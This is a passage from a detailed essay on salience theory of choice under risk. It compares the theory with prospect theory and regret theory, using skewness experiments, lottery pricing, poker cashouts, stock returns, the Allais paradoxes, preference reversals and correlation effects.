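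A prospect theorist could reply with a more curved value function. With the same weighting curve, people would refuse the gamble for $400 at any exponent below about 0.68, and they would still accept the one at $2,100 at an exponent of 0.5. Bordalo and colleagues note that George Wu and Richard Gonzalez estimated exponents of 0.5 and 0.37 from two other sets of choices, and they take this instability as a sign that choice depends on context. Their objection has some force, because with an exponent of 0.5, Tversky and Kahneman's 5% chance of $100 would be worth under $2, compared with the students' $14. But salience theory's reference values don't produce $14 either. The two experiments seem to give conflicting evidence about how attractive a 5% chance is at low stakes, and neither theory fits both with a single set of parameters.

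### Skewness with the variance held fixed

The 35 problems don't show what people like about a long shot. With the loss fixed at $20, a lower chance of winning requires a larger prize, which raises the variance of the gamble from 400 at even odds to 39,600 at a 1% chance of winning. Someone who just enjoyed large swings would also gamble more as the chance of winning fell.

Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster separate the two by holding both the expected value and the variance fixed while changing the skewness. For a lottery with two payoffs, where q is the probability of the higher one, skewness is

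(1 − 2q) / √(q × (1 − q)).

The skewness of a lottery with two payoffs is zero at even odds, about 6.9 when the probability q of the higher payoff is 2%, and −1.5 when q is 80%. Sebastian Ebert showed that for any expected value, variance and skewness, there is exactly one such lottery. An experimenter can therefore change the skewness while keeping the expected value and variance fixed, as long as both payoffs can change.

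When skewness rises in this way, the lower payoff moves up towards the expected value E, and the higher payoff moves further above it. By the ordering property, the loss relative to E becomes less salient and the gain more salient. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster prove that for each expected value and variance there is a single threshold, Ŝ, such that a salient thinker prefers the lottery to its expected value if and only if the lottery's skewness is above Ŝ.

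At zero skewness, the gain and the loss are the same size. If no payoff is negative, diminishing sensitivity makes the loss more salient, so Ŝ is positive. If no payoff is positive, the better outcome is closer to zero and therefore more salient, so Ŝ is negative. This is the fourfold pattern again, with skewness in place of the chance of winning. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster also show that Ŝ falls as the expected value rises, if all payoffs are positive and the salience function has the decreasing level effect.

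They tested these predictions in an experiment with 62 students in Düsseldorf in January 2018. Each student made twelve choices, in random order, between a lottery and its expected value. Every lottery had a variance of 225. Six had an expected value of 30 points, and the other six were the same lotteries with 20 points added to each payoff. Two points were worth €1, and the students were paid for one randomly chosen decision, which came to €21 on average.

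The table lists the six lotteries with an expected value of 30. The last column gives a salient thinker's certainty equivalent in the smooth model, using weights proportional to π × δ^(−σ) and the reference values of δ and a. These values are illustrative calculations, not estimates from the experiment.

| Lottery | Skewness | Certainty equivalent in the smooth model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 37.5, otherwise 0 | −1.5 | 28.01 |
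| 64% chance of 41.25, otherwise 10 | −0.6 | 29.17 |
| 50% chance of 45, otherwise 15 | 0 | 29.67 |
| 20% chance of 60, otherwise 22.5 | 1.5 | 30.39 |
| 10% chance of 75, otherwise 25 | 2.7 | 30.54 |
| 2% chance of 135, otherwise 27.85 | 6.9 | 30.49 |

The share of students who chose the lottery rose with every step up in skewness, at both expected values. In a regression, each additional unit of skewness was associated with a 9.7 percentage point increase in that share, and the higher expected value with a 14.5 point increase. The share rose most between the symmetric lottery and the one with a skewness of 1.5, which is roughly where the theory predicts people will switch to the lottery.

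Individual choices were also fairly orderly. Of the 62 students, 39 switched once, at both expected values, from the sure amount to the lottery as skewness rose. Only one student consistently switched the other way. Of those 39 or so students, 89% chose the lottery at least as often at the higher expected value as at the lower one, and 51% chose it more often.

One result fits the usual salience function badly. Only a minority took the 20% chance of 60 points, but a large majority took the same lottery with 20 points added to each payoff. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster suggest that the lower payoff was slightly more salient in the first case and the higher payoff in the second. But under the example function with a = 0.1, the higher payoff is clearly more salient in both cases. Their explanation works only if diminishing sensitivity at these stakes is stronger than in that function.

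Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster also concede that cumulative prospect theory can explain the whole experiment if its weighting curve overweights moderate as well as small probabilities and its value function has a suitable shape. Expected utility theory cannot explain the results if it assumes the concave utility that makes people avoid symmetric gambles. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people like skewness, but only weak evidence about why. Their case against prospect theory rests on a second experiment, about how skewed two lotteries are relative to each other.

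### More skewness is not always better

Under cumulative prospect theory, a firm could earn arbitrarily large profit margins by selling sufficiently skewed lotteries with a fixed expected value. As the prize grows and its probability shrinks, the buyer overweights that probability by an ever larger factor. For the result on profit margins, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster cite work by Marc Oliver Rieger and Mei Wang, and by Eduardo Azevedo and Daniel Gottlieb.

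For a salient thinker, the factor has an upper limit. Raising a lottery's skewness makes its prize more salient but also less likely, and salience can't rise indefinitely. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster prove that, for a given expected value and variance, the gap between a lottery's certainty equivalent and its expected value approaches zero as skewness grows without limit. Her willingness to pay therefore rises with skewness at first and later falls. In the calculation above, it peaks at about 30.56 points when skewness is close to 4 and falls to about 30.18 when skewness is 30.

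The peak is only 2% above the expected value, because a variance of 225 leaves little room for a large prize. A seller who can also choose the variance can do better, but only up to a limit.

### How much can a lottery ticket cost?

The limit is simple to calculate from the rank-based weights. (The calculation is original, though it uses only the 2012 model.) Suppose a ticket costs t and pays a single prize X with probability p. The best case for the seller is that winning is the more salient state. The buyer then values the ticket at

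p × X / (p + (1 − p) × δ).

The denominator is never below δ, so the ticket is worth at most its expected value divided by δ. She buys only if the ticket is worth at least its price t, so its expected value must be at least δt. At δ = 0.7, she will not buy a single-prize ticket that returns less than 70% of its price on average, however large the prize. Likewise, she will not insure against a single possible loss if the expected claim is less than 70% of the premium.

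Some real gambles meet this condition. A bet on one number in American roulette wins with probability 1/38 and pays back 36 times the stake, so it returns about 95% of the stake on average. A salient thinker with the reference values values a $1 bet at $1.34. But the American lottery Powerball and Europe's EuroMillions put only half of their ticket revenue into prizes. The $2 ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million also returns half its price on average. At δ = 0.7, a salient thinker values that ticket at only $1.43. She would buy it only if δ were about 0.5 or lower.

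Real draws have many prizes, which loosens the limit in the rank-based model. Suppose the organiser adds a $1,000 prize with a chance of one in 100 million, at an expected cost of a thousandth of a cent per ticket. Both prizes are more salient than losing, so losing drops to third in the ranking. The weight on the jackpot is now about 1/0.7² times its probability, the ticket is worth $2.04 to her, and she buys it. This is another result of the jumps in the ranking that Kontek criticised.

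In the smooth version, with weights proportional to π × δ^(−σ), no state's odds can rise by more than a factor of 1/δ, so any ticket is worth at most its expected value divided by δ, no matter how many prizes it has. With a = 0.1, the buyer values the original ticket at only about $1.02, well below that maximum, because losing $2 is nearly as salient to her as winning $1 million.

Cumulative prospect theory errs in the other direction. Under Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight more than 200 times its probability, and the $2 ticket is worth about $69 to the buyer. If buyers valued tickets that highly, lotteries could charge far more than they do.

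People may also buy tickets for reasons that neither calculation includes. Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, for example, proposed in 2005 that people deliberately inflate the chance of a good outcome because they enjoy looking forward to it. On that view, ticket buyers are paying partly for the enjoyment of hoping to win in the days before the draw.

### Poker players who can cash out

Most evidence on skewness from outside the laboratory is seriously weakened because nobody knows what odds people had in mind. Online poker offers a way around this. In August 2019 the site Pokerstars introduced an option called the all-in cashout. When a player has bet everything and only the remaining cards can decide the hand, the site shows each player the probability of winning and offers a sure payment of 99% of the expected winnings. For instance, a player with a 20% chance of winning $2.79 can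 take 55 cents instead.

Dertwinkel-Kalt, Kasinger and Schneider (2024), in *Skewness Preferences*, analysed 4,450,585 of these decisions, which 83,219 players made between January 2020 and June 2021. They looked only at hands with two players left. If one player has an 80% chance of winning the pot, the other has a 20% chance, so the two face gambles with equal variance and opposite skewness. The favourite's gamble is negatively skewed because it carries a small chance of a large disappointment.

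Players cashed out in 20.0% of cases when their gamble was negatively skewed, and in 14.2% when it was positively skewed. The favourite also has more money at stake on average, so the researchers ran regressions that held expected value and variance constant. An increase of one standard deviation in skewness reduced the chance of cashing out by 2.3 percentage points, while variance had almost no effect. The difference also appeared in pots above $100, where players cashed out of 13.7% of negatively skewed gambles and 9.7% of positively skewed ones.

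Inexperience does not seem to explain the result. The effect was 3.3 points among players who had made many such decisions and 1.3 points among the rest. It was largest, at about five points, among experienced players who had lost money overall. Among experienced players who had made a profit, it was about one point.

The main rival explanation is loss aversion. A player may compare the cashout with what she has already put into the pot. The favourite can usually recover that amount by cashing out, while the underdog would have to accept a certain loss. The two explanations can be separated because money from players who folded sometimes makes the underdog's cashout worth more than she put in. Among players with a 30% to 50% chance of winning, 18.2% cashed out when this gave them a gain, compared with 13.3% when it meant a loss. Once the regression accounts for this, the effect of skewness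 falls from 2.3 points to 0.9. The remaining effect is statistically significant, but loss aversion may explain more than half of the original one.

The study also supports skewness preferences in general more than salience theory itself, because, as Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues point out, prospect theory, regret theory and most other behavioural models make the same prediction. Salience theory also does not predict the overall level of risk-taking well. With δ = 0.7, the theory predicts that a player with an 80% chance of winning $2.79 will value the gamble at about $2.06 and take the $2.21 on offer, yet four out of five players with negatively skewed gambles played on. Poker players probably like risk more than most people do, and the site plays out the hand by default if they don't answer within twelve seconds.

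### Stocks that stand out

If investors overpay for shares with a salient chance of a large gain, those shares should earn less afterwards. Cosemans and Frehen (2021), in *Salience Theory and Stock Prices*, tested this prediction on American stocks. They assumed that investors judge a stock by its daily returns over the past month and compare each return with the market's return that day. A 5% rise stands out when the market is flat, but not when every stock rises 5%. For each stock, they subtracted the ordinary average daily return from the salience-weighted average. The difference is positive when the stock's best days were its most salient.

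The stocks with the highest scores did later earn less than those with the lowest. In the working-paper version, Cosemans and Frehen (2016) put the gap between the top and bottom tenths at 1.91% a month when every stock counts equally, and 0.80% when larger companies count for more. They also found that the score predicted returns less well when it was calculated without comparing each stock's returns with the rest of the market's. This is evidence for salience theory, because a general taste for skewed stocks would not depend on what other stocks did on the same day.

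However, a stock with a salient good day has often had a good month, and stocks that do well one month tend to do worse the next. This pattern, known as short-term reversal, could produce the same result without salience. Cosemans and Frehen controlled for the previous month's return, and also left a month's gap between calculating the score and measuring returns. The score still predicted returns, and it also did so after they controlled for common measures of how much a stock resembles a lottery ticket, such as its highest daily return.

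Cakici and Zaremba (2022), in *Salience theory and the cross-section of stock returns*, reached a much less favourable conclusion from three decades of data on 49 countries. They initially found the same negative relationship, but attributed a substantial part of it to short-term reversal. The rest came mainly from microcaps, the smallest listed companies, and mostly followed steep market falls or jumps in volatility. Outside these conditions, they found no salience effect.

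The two studies' results are closer than they seem. The American gap was already much smaller when large companies were given more weight, and Cosemans and Frehen found a stronger effect in stocks that are costly for professional investors to trade against. Even if many investors are salient thinkers, this kind of mispricing could well survive only in tiny companies, because professionals would correct it elsewhere. Still, stock prices offer little support for salience theory as an account of the whole market.

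*Trust and Lottery-Related Anomalies* (Bradrania and Gao, 2026) offers a different explanation for the popularity of lottery-like stocks. Bradrania and Gao studied 8,875 companies listed on Nasdaq between 1996 and 2018, and compared regions of the United States by how far people there say that most others can be trusted. They identified lottery-like stocks by their highest daily return in the previous month. In high-trust regions, the most lottery-like tenth of stocks earned 1.34% a month less than the least lottery-like tenth. In low-trust regions, the gap was 0.87% and not statistically significant. Bradrania and Gao argue that trusting investors are less sceptical of optimistic stories about a company's future, and so overestimate the chance of a huge gain. In salience theory, by contrast, people know the odds but still give the large gain too much weight. The two explanations are easy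 to tell apart in a casino or a poker room, where the odds are public, but cannot be told apart from share prices alone.

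## The Allais paradoxes, preference reversals and framing

People who buy lottery tickets or insurance compare a gamble with a sure amount. If salience theory is right, a gamble can look better or worse depending on the alternative, because the alternative affects which payoffs stand out. In 1953 Maurice Allais presented two pairs of choices in which something like this happens as counterexamples to expected utility theory. Psychologists later found that people often choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.

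### The common-consequence paradox

In Kahneman and Tversky's version, people first choose between $2,400 for sure and a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 33%, $2,400 with probability 66% and nothing with probability 1%. Most take the sure $2,400. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and most prefer the $2,500 gamble. The two choices differ only in a 66% chance of $2,400, which both options include in the first choice and neither includes in the second. The independence axiom implies that this common consequence should not affect which option people prefer.

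Bordalo and colleagues derive both choices from the ranking of the states. The first choice has three:

| State (gamble, sure amount) | Probability | Salience rank |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2,400) | 1% | 1 |
| (2,500, 2,400) | 33% | 2 |
| (2,400, 2,400) | 66% | 3 |

The ranking needs only ordering and diminishing sensitivity. A gap between 0 and 2,400 is more salient than one between 0 and 100, which is more salient than the same $100 gap between 2,400 and 2,500. The third state has no gap and drops out of the comparison. The salient thinker therefore takes the sure amount if

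0.01 × 2,400 > δ × 0.33 × 100,

which means 24 > 33δ, or δ below about 0.73.

In the second choice, people presumably treat the two lotteries as independent, so there are four states:

| State (riskier, safer) | Probability | Salience rank |
|---|---|---|
| (2,500, 0) | 21.78% | 1 |
| (0, 2,400) | 22.78% | 2 |
| (2,500, 2,400) | 11.22% | 3 |
| (0, 0) | 44.22% | 4 |

She takes the riskier lottery if

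544.50 − 546.72δ + 11.22δ² > 0.

The left side falls as δ rises, but it is still 9 at δ = 1, so she takes the riskier lottery whatever her δ. In the first choice only the gamble can pay nothing, and that possibility holds her attention. In the second choice both lotteries can pay nothing, so the larger prize stands out instead. (If a single draw decided both lotteries, the theory would predict no switch, a prediction that belongs with the evidence on correlated gambles.)

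Prospect theory explains the same switch with its weighting curve. Under Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, the 1% chance of nothing gets a weight of almost 9% in the first choice. In the second, raising the chance of winning from 33% to 34% adds only about half a percentage point of weight. These weights make the first gamble worth about $2,190, far less than the sure $2,400. A salient thinker with δ = 0.7 values it at $2,398.41, so she prefers the sure amount by less than two dollars. Even at δ = 0.5 the margin is only about $22. Both theories predict the sure choice, but prospect theory more easily explains why so many people make it.

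### The common-ratio paradox

Most people prefer a 90% chance of $3,000 to a 45% chance of $6,000. Yet most prefer a 0.1% chance of $6,000 to a 0.2% chance of $3,000. In both choices the larger prize is half as likely as the smaller one, so under expected utility theory anyone who prefers the $3,000 gamble in the first choice would also prefer it in the second.

The payoffs, and therefore the salience ranks, are the same in both choices, so the ranking alone can't explain the switch. Only the states' probabilities change. The last two columns below give each state's probability multiplied by the riskier lottery's advantage in that state.

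| State (riskier, safer) | Rank | 45% against 90% | 0.1% against 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6,000, 0) | 1 | +$270 | +$5.988 |
| (0, 3,000) | 2 | −$1,485 | −$5.994 |
| (6,000, 3,000) | 3 | +$1,215 | +$0.006 |
| (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each column adds up to zero, since the lotteries have the same expected value. The salient thinker multiplies the second row by δ and the third by δ². At δ = 0.7, the first column then adds up to −$174 and the second to +$1.80, so she switches, as most people do.

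When winning is likely, the riskier lottery gains most of its advantage in the state where both lotteries win. That state is not very salient, so the decision maker discounts it heavily. When winning is unlikely, the lotteries almost never win together. Her choice then depends on two contrasts, $6,000 versus nothing and $3,000 versus nothing, and the first is more salient.

More generally, if p is the chance of winning the smaller prize, she takes the safer lottery when p is at least 2/(2 + δ), which is about 74% at δ = 0.7. Any δ between about 0.22 and 1 produces the observed pair of choices.

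In prospect theory, the probability weighting curve makes small probabilities look more alike. With the median estimates, a 45% chance gets 56% of the weight of a 90% chance, but a 0.1% chance gets 66% of the weight of a 0.2% chance. This makes the $6,000 relatively more attractive in the second choice, as it should. But with the median value function, x^0.88, the theory still narrowly favours the $6,000 in the first choice. It would favour the other option if the exponent were below about 0.85.

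Bordalo and colleagues criticize prospect theory for needing a different property of the weighting curve to explain each paradox, while salience theory uses the same few assumptions throughout. This advantage is modest, since Tversky and Kahneman's single formula for the curve has both properties.

### Does the common-ratio effect survive better tests?

The common-ratio effect has come into doubt because noise in people's choices can produce the same pattern. Suppose a woman maximises expected utility and slightly prefers the safer option. If an experimenter divides all the probabilities by four, the difference in expected utility between her options also shrinks to a quarter. Random errors of a fixed size will then lead her to choose the riskier option more often. A group of people like her would seem to show the common-ratio effect without violating the independence axiom.

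McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 people for valuations instead of choices. They found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) object in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that noise can distort valuations too. If utility is curved, errors that average zero in utility need not average zero in dollars. They prove that, under one common model of noise, expected utility is compatible with almost any pair of average valuations. They recommend a stricter test of choices, which requires a majority to take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Noise can push a person's choices towards an even split, but under a wide range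 of models it can't make her choose her less preferred option more than half the time.

Of 143 earlier experiments, 41% pass this test and 7% show the reverse pattern. In McGranaghan and colleagues' 2024 experiments, each pattern appears 10% of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute much of this gap to the choice of payoffs and probabilities. They simulated a person who follows prospect theory, and she switched in the expected direction in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of payoffs and probabilities. In the rest, one option was usually too attractive for the change in probabilities to alter her choice.

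The stricter test is less reliable when it pools people with different tastes. Suppose 60 people in 100 slightly prefer the safer option and 40 strongly prefer the riskier one. In the first choice, 5% of the 60 pick the riskier option by mistake and almost none of the 40 make the opposite mistake, so the safer option gets 57% of the choices. Dividing the probabilities by four could raise the error rates to 34% in the first group and 5% in the second. The safer option's share would then fall to about 42%, even though everyone's preferences follow expected utility.

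Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, avoid this problem by testing each person separately. In Zurich, 115 students each made 198 choices, facing each of 18 pairs of lotteries eleven times. The researchers also recorded how long each choice took, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. They inferred that a student preferred x to y only if, for every length of time, she had chosen x within that time at least as often as y. This rule doesn't require any particular utility function or distribution of errors.

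The method identified a preference in about 89% of cases. In one of the three common-ratio sets, 9% of the students preferred the riskier option when the safer one was certain, and 61% preferred it when the probabilities were lower. The other two gave similar results. The common-consequence effect was smaller and appeared in two of three sets. These results are good evidence that the common-ratio effect is not just noise, at least with payoffs and probabilities close to the classic ones.

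The effects look different elsewhere. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, point out that 48 of the 143 earlier common-ratio experiments used the same probabilities as Kahneman and Tversky. They tried 20 combinations of probabilities with 2,102 participants, linking the two paradoxes through three choices like these:

- $27 for sure, or a 90% chance of $35.
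- $27 for sure, or a gamble that pays $35 with probability 9%, $27 with probability 90% and nothing otherwise.
- A 10% chance of $27, or a 9% chance of $35.

The first and last choices test the common-ratio effect, and the last two test the common-consequence effect. Participants stated how large the bigger prize would have to be to make the options equally good. Both effects appeared on average near the classic probabilities. Across much of the remaining range of probabilities, the common-ratio effect was modest and the common-consequence effect was reversed. McGranaghan and colleagues show that the leading alternatives to expected utility, including the usual forms of prospect theory, can't produce this combination.

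Salience theory can't produce it either. In the second choice, the 90% chance of $27 matches the sure $27, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The remaining 9% chance of $35 and 1% chance of nothing are in the same proportion as in the first choice, with the same contrasts. A salient thinker must therefore require the same prize in the first two choices. If she shows the common-ratio effect, she must show an equally large common-consequence effect in the usual direction. This holds in both the rank-based and smooth versions, with any value function. So the theory accounts for the Allais paradoxes in the choices that Allais, Kahneman and Tversky studied, but it does not describe how people respond to these changes in general.

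### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose a lottery with a likely, modest prize over one with an unlikely, large prize, but ask a higher price for the second. Economists call this a preference reversal. Neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory can explain it, because each gives a lottery a single value regardless of the alternative.

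A salient thinker can behave this way because pricing a lottery puts it in a different context. Bordalo and colleagues assume that when she prices a lottery alone, she compares it with having nothing. Losing pays the same as having nothing, so only winning stands out. She therefore values a prize X with probability p at p × X / (p + (1 − p) × δ), which is more than its expected value. The denominator is smaller when p is smaller, so if two lotteries have the same expected value, she puts a higher price on the one with the less likely prize.

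The common-ratio lotteries produce a preference reversal. Offered a 90% chance of $3,000 or a 45% chance of $6,000, a salient thinker with δ = 0.7 chooses the $3,000 lottery. But if she prices them separately, she asks about $2,784 for the $3,000 lottery and about $3,234 for the $6,000 one. This fits Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's 1990 finding that most reversals come from overpricing the long shot rather than underpricing the safer lottery.

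The reversal depends on the assumption that she prices each lottery by comparing it with nothing. Suppose she instead compared it with the sure amount she would find just as good. Winning nothing would then be the most salient outcome, and she would price the $6,000 lottery at about $2,185 and the $3,000 one at about $2,589, so the reversal would disappear. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that reversals arise under narrower conditions with this method, and note that experiments using it found significantly fewer of them. A shopper facing a posted price also compares the lottery with money she could keep, so a seller can't assume she will pay what she would ask for the lottery when pricing it alone.

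Bordalo and colleagues tested their explanation with two lotteries, a 31% chance of $16 and a 97% chance of $4. Some participants priced a lottery immediately after choosing between the two, while others priced it later, after unrelated questions. The table shows the average prices given by those who had chosen the safer lottery, alongside the values a salient thinker would assign at δ = 0.7 and a = 0.1.

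| Lottery | Average price alone | Average price in comparison | Model alone | Model in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% chance of $4 | $4.60 | $4.30 | $3.92 | $3.90 |
| 31% chance of $16 | $5.20 | $4.10 | $6.25 | $3.96 |

On average, people priced the long shot above the safer lottery when they priced each lottery on its own, but below it when they compared the two. The safer lottery's average price was above its $4 prize in both cases, so some participants must have misunderstood the task.

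Each person in the experiment priced each lottery only once, one alone and the other in comparison, so that people couldn't adjust one price to match another. The experiment therefore shows reversals only as differences between groups, not within any individual. Bordalo and colleagues drew randomly from the two sets of prices and estimated that about 54% of those who chose the safer lottery would have shown the standard reversal.

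With the reference values, the model also narrowly predicts the wrong choice for this pair. The long shot has the higher expected value, $4.96 against $3.88, and a salient thinker chooses the safer lottery only if δ is between about 0.06 and 0.68. The reference δ is just outside this range, and about half of the participants chose each lottery.

### Pricing with the other gamble in view

If comparison removes the overpricing, showing people the other lottery should reduce reversals. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel (2022), in *Attention and salience in preference reversals*, tested this in an online experiment with 256 people and a laboratory eye-tracking experiment with 64. Participants chose between a long shot and a safer lottery, and priced each one in separate tasks. In some pricing tasks, the screen also showed a slightly altered version of the other lottery, and in others it showed black circles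 instead.

Seeing the other lottery did not reduce reversals. When people online chose the safer lottery, they priced the long shot higher in 70.3% of cases if the other lottery was visible and in 67.5% if it was not. The laboratory rates were 62.6% and 60.5%. The researchers also found no effect for the 2012 pair, which they included in the laboratory experiment.

The eye movements suggest one reason, which is that participants looked at the other lottery only about twice while pricing. Each look lowered the price of a long shot by roughly 0.10 Swiss francs, from an average of about 16 francs. This effect was in the predicted direction but much too small to prevent reversals. During choices, participants' eyes moved more often between the payoffs in the least salient state than between those in the most salient one. That could be because similar numbers take longer to compare, in which case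 eye movements are a poor measure of salience.

A defender of the theory could reply that participants still compared each lottery with nothing, even when another lottery was on the screen. This is possible, but it makes the explanation hard to test unless the theory specifies which alternatives people will consider. The 2012 experiment remains suggestive, but the later experiments test the explanation more directly and cover many more lotteries, so comparison with nothing is probably not the main cause of preference reversals.

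Another explanation is that a question about money draws attention to money. *Attentional shifts and preference reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel, 2021), an earlier eye-tracking study, compared pricing lotteries in money with evaluating them in a way that did not mention money. When people had to name a price, they looked more at the prizes and less at the probabilities. This would inflate the price of a long shot whether or not another lottery was visible.

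### Lives saved and lives lost

Describing the same outcomes differently can also reverse a choice. In a problem Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first programme. The same programmes can also be described by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people will die. Under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will. Given this description, most people choose the second programme.

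A salient thinker treats lives saved as gains and lives lost as losses. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, the difference between saving nobody and saving 200 stands out more than the difference between saving 600 and saving 200. At δ = 0.7 she values the gamble at about 156 lives saved, so she prefers the certain 200. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the most salient outcome is that nobody dies. She then values the gamble at about 350 deaths and prefers it to 400 certain deaths.

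Prospect theory makes the same predictions. Its value function flattens as gains or losses grow, so saving 600 lives feels less than three times as good as saving 200, and losing 600 feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400. Its probability weighting favors the same choices. Bordalo and colleagues don't need the curved value function, but this problem gives no reason to prefer either theory. Both also assume that people accept the wording they are given, and neither explains why someone who reads that 200 people will be saved does not also think of the 400 who will die.

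## Does it matter how two gambles are correlated?

A salient thinker's choice between two gambles can depend on whether the same coin flip determines both outcomes or each gamble has its own flip. An experimenter can therefore test salience theory by changing which payoffs occur together while keeping each gamble's payoffs and odds the same. Prospect theory and expected utility theory both predict that this change will not affect the choice.

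Economists call such a change in choice a correlation effect. It distinguishes salience theory from prospect theory better than the evidence on lottery tickets or insurance does, because no weighting curve or value function could produce it.

### Relative skewness

Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster express the prediction in terms of skewness. They define the skewness of lottery A relative to lottery B as the skewness of the difference between their payoffs, A minus B, across states. A is skewed relative to B if this value is positive, which typically means that A pays slightly less than B in most states and much more in a few. A's relative skewness equals its own skewness if B is a sure amount, but depends on how the two lotteries are correlated if B is also a gamble.

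They work with Mao pairs, named after an economist who surveyed company managers in a 1970 study. The two lotteries in a Mao pair have the same expected value and variance, and their skewness is equal in size but opposite in sign. In one pair, the negatively skewed lottery pays €120 with probability 90% and nothing otherwise. The positively skewed lottery pays €216 with probability 10% and €96 otherwise. Both have an expected value of €108 and a variance of 1,296. The table shows the possible outcomes when the lotteries' correlation is perfectly negative and when it is as positive as the probabilities allow.

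| Correlation | Negatively skewed lottery | Positively skewed lottery | Probability | Lead of the positively skewed lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 120 | 96 | 90% | −24 |
| Negative | 0 | 216 | 10% | +216 |
| Positive | 120 | 96 | 80% | −24 |
| Positive | 0 | 96 | 10% | +96 |
| Positive | 120 | 216 | 10% | +96 |

The lead in the last column has a skewness of 2.7 under negative correlation and 1.5 under positive correlation. A salient thinker chooses the positively skewed lottery in both cases. Under negative correlation, for example, the state (0, 216) is more salient, and at δ = 0.7 her comparison gives 0.1 × 216 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 24, or about +6.5.

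The outcome differs for a less skewed pair with the same expected value and variance. The negatively skewed lottery pays €135 with probability 64% and €60 otherwise, and the positively skewed one pays €156 with probability 36% and €81 otherwise.

| Correlation | Negatively skewed lottery | Positively skewed lottery | Probability | Lead of the positively skewed lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 135 | 81 | 64% | −54 |
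| Negative | 60 | 156 | 36% | +96 |
| Positive | 135 | 81 | 28% | −54 |
| Positive | 60 | 81 | 36% | +21 |
| Positive | 135 | 156 | 36% | +21 |

Under negative correlation, the positively skewed lottery's €96 lead stands out, and the salient thinker chooses that lottery. Positive correlation removes the state with the €96 lead. The largest gap is then the €54 by which the positively skewed lottery falls behind, and the skewness of its lead changes from 0.6 to −1.0. With the example salience function, her comparison becomes −0.28 × 54 + 0.7 × 0.36 × 21 + 0.49 × 0.36 × 21, or about −6.1, so she switches to the other lottery, as she would at any δ below 1.

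Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster show that the sign of relative skewness can change in this way only if each lottery's own skewness is below about 1.15. Salience theory therefore predicts a correlation effect for mildly skewed Mao pairs and little or none for strongly skewed ones.

### Regret theory and Lanzani's formula

Regret theory makes similar predictions from a different psychological idea. David Bell proposed it in 1982, as did Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. A person feels regret when she sees that the lottery she rejected would have paid more, and she anticipates this regret when choosing. If large payoff gaps cause disproportionate regret, she will give extra weight to the states in which the payoffs differ most.

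Fabian Herweg and Daniel Müller found in 2021 that, for choices between two options, Loomes and Sugden's 1982 regret theory is a special case of salience theory (Loewenfeld and Zheng, 2025, *Salience or event-splitting?*). Salience theory is in turn a special case of the more general regret theory that Loomes and Sugden published in 1987.

Lanzani's axioms for correlation-sensitive preferences lead to a formula that makes the family resemblance clear. A person prefers the lottery paying x to the lottery paying y if

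Σ π(x, y) × φ(x, y) > 0,

where π(x, y) is the probability that those two payoffs occur together, and φ(x, y) measures how strongly that state favours the first lottery. Swapping the payoffs reverses the sign of φ. In the smooth version of salience theory, φ(x, y) is (x − y) × σ(x, y). In expected utility theory it is u(x) − u(y), and the sum then splits into the expected utility of one lottery minus that of the other. Each part depends only on its own lottery, so the correlation drops out. Lanzani shows that φ must take this form if the preferences are transitive, which is why choices that respond to correlation require giving up transitivity. (The rank-based version doesn't fit the formula, because a state's rank depends on the other states.)

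Salience theory and regret theory overlap so much that an experiment with two gambles can rarely show which is right. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster argue that regret is an unlikely explanation for their results on sure amounts. Students who took the sure amount never learned what the lottery would have paid, so they had nothing to regret, and anyone keen to avoid regret should always have taken the sure amount. Bordalo and colleagues add that regret theory has no reference point, so it cannot explain why describing outcomes as gains or losses changes choices. But both theories predict that correlation affects choices, so evidence that it doesn't would count against both.

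### Cycles and dominated choices

A simple example shows what the loss of transitivity involves. One draw, with three equally likely results, decides what these lotteries pay in dollars:

| Lottery | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Lotteries A, B and C each pay $10, $20 or $30 with equal probability. A pays $10 less than B in two cases and $20 more in the third. The $20 gap stands out, so a salient thinker prefers A to B. For the same reason, she prefers B to C and C to A. With the reference values, she would pay $1 for each exchange in both the rank-based and smooth versions. If she starts with B, she pays to swap it for A, then A for C, and then C for B. She then has B again and is $3 poorer.

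She can also choose a lottery that is plainly worse. Suppose we add a dollar to B's payoff on every result. B's possible payoffs are then $11, $21 and $31, and A's are $10, $20 and $30, with the same odds. B dominates A, but she still chooses A because of the result on which A pays $30 and B pays $11.

Bordalo and colleagues reply with the editing assumption from their die example, in which a person discards one of two rearranged lotteries at random. They let her discard dominated lotteries too, arguing that the rearrangement or the dominance is itself what stands out. This is believable for a table with three columns but less so for one with twenty, and the theory doesn't specify when a person will fail to notice the rearrangement or dominance.

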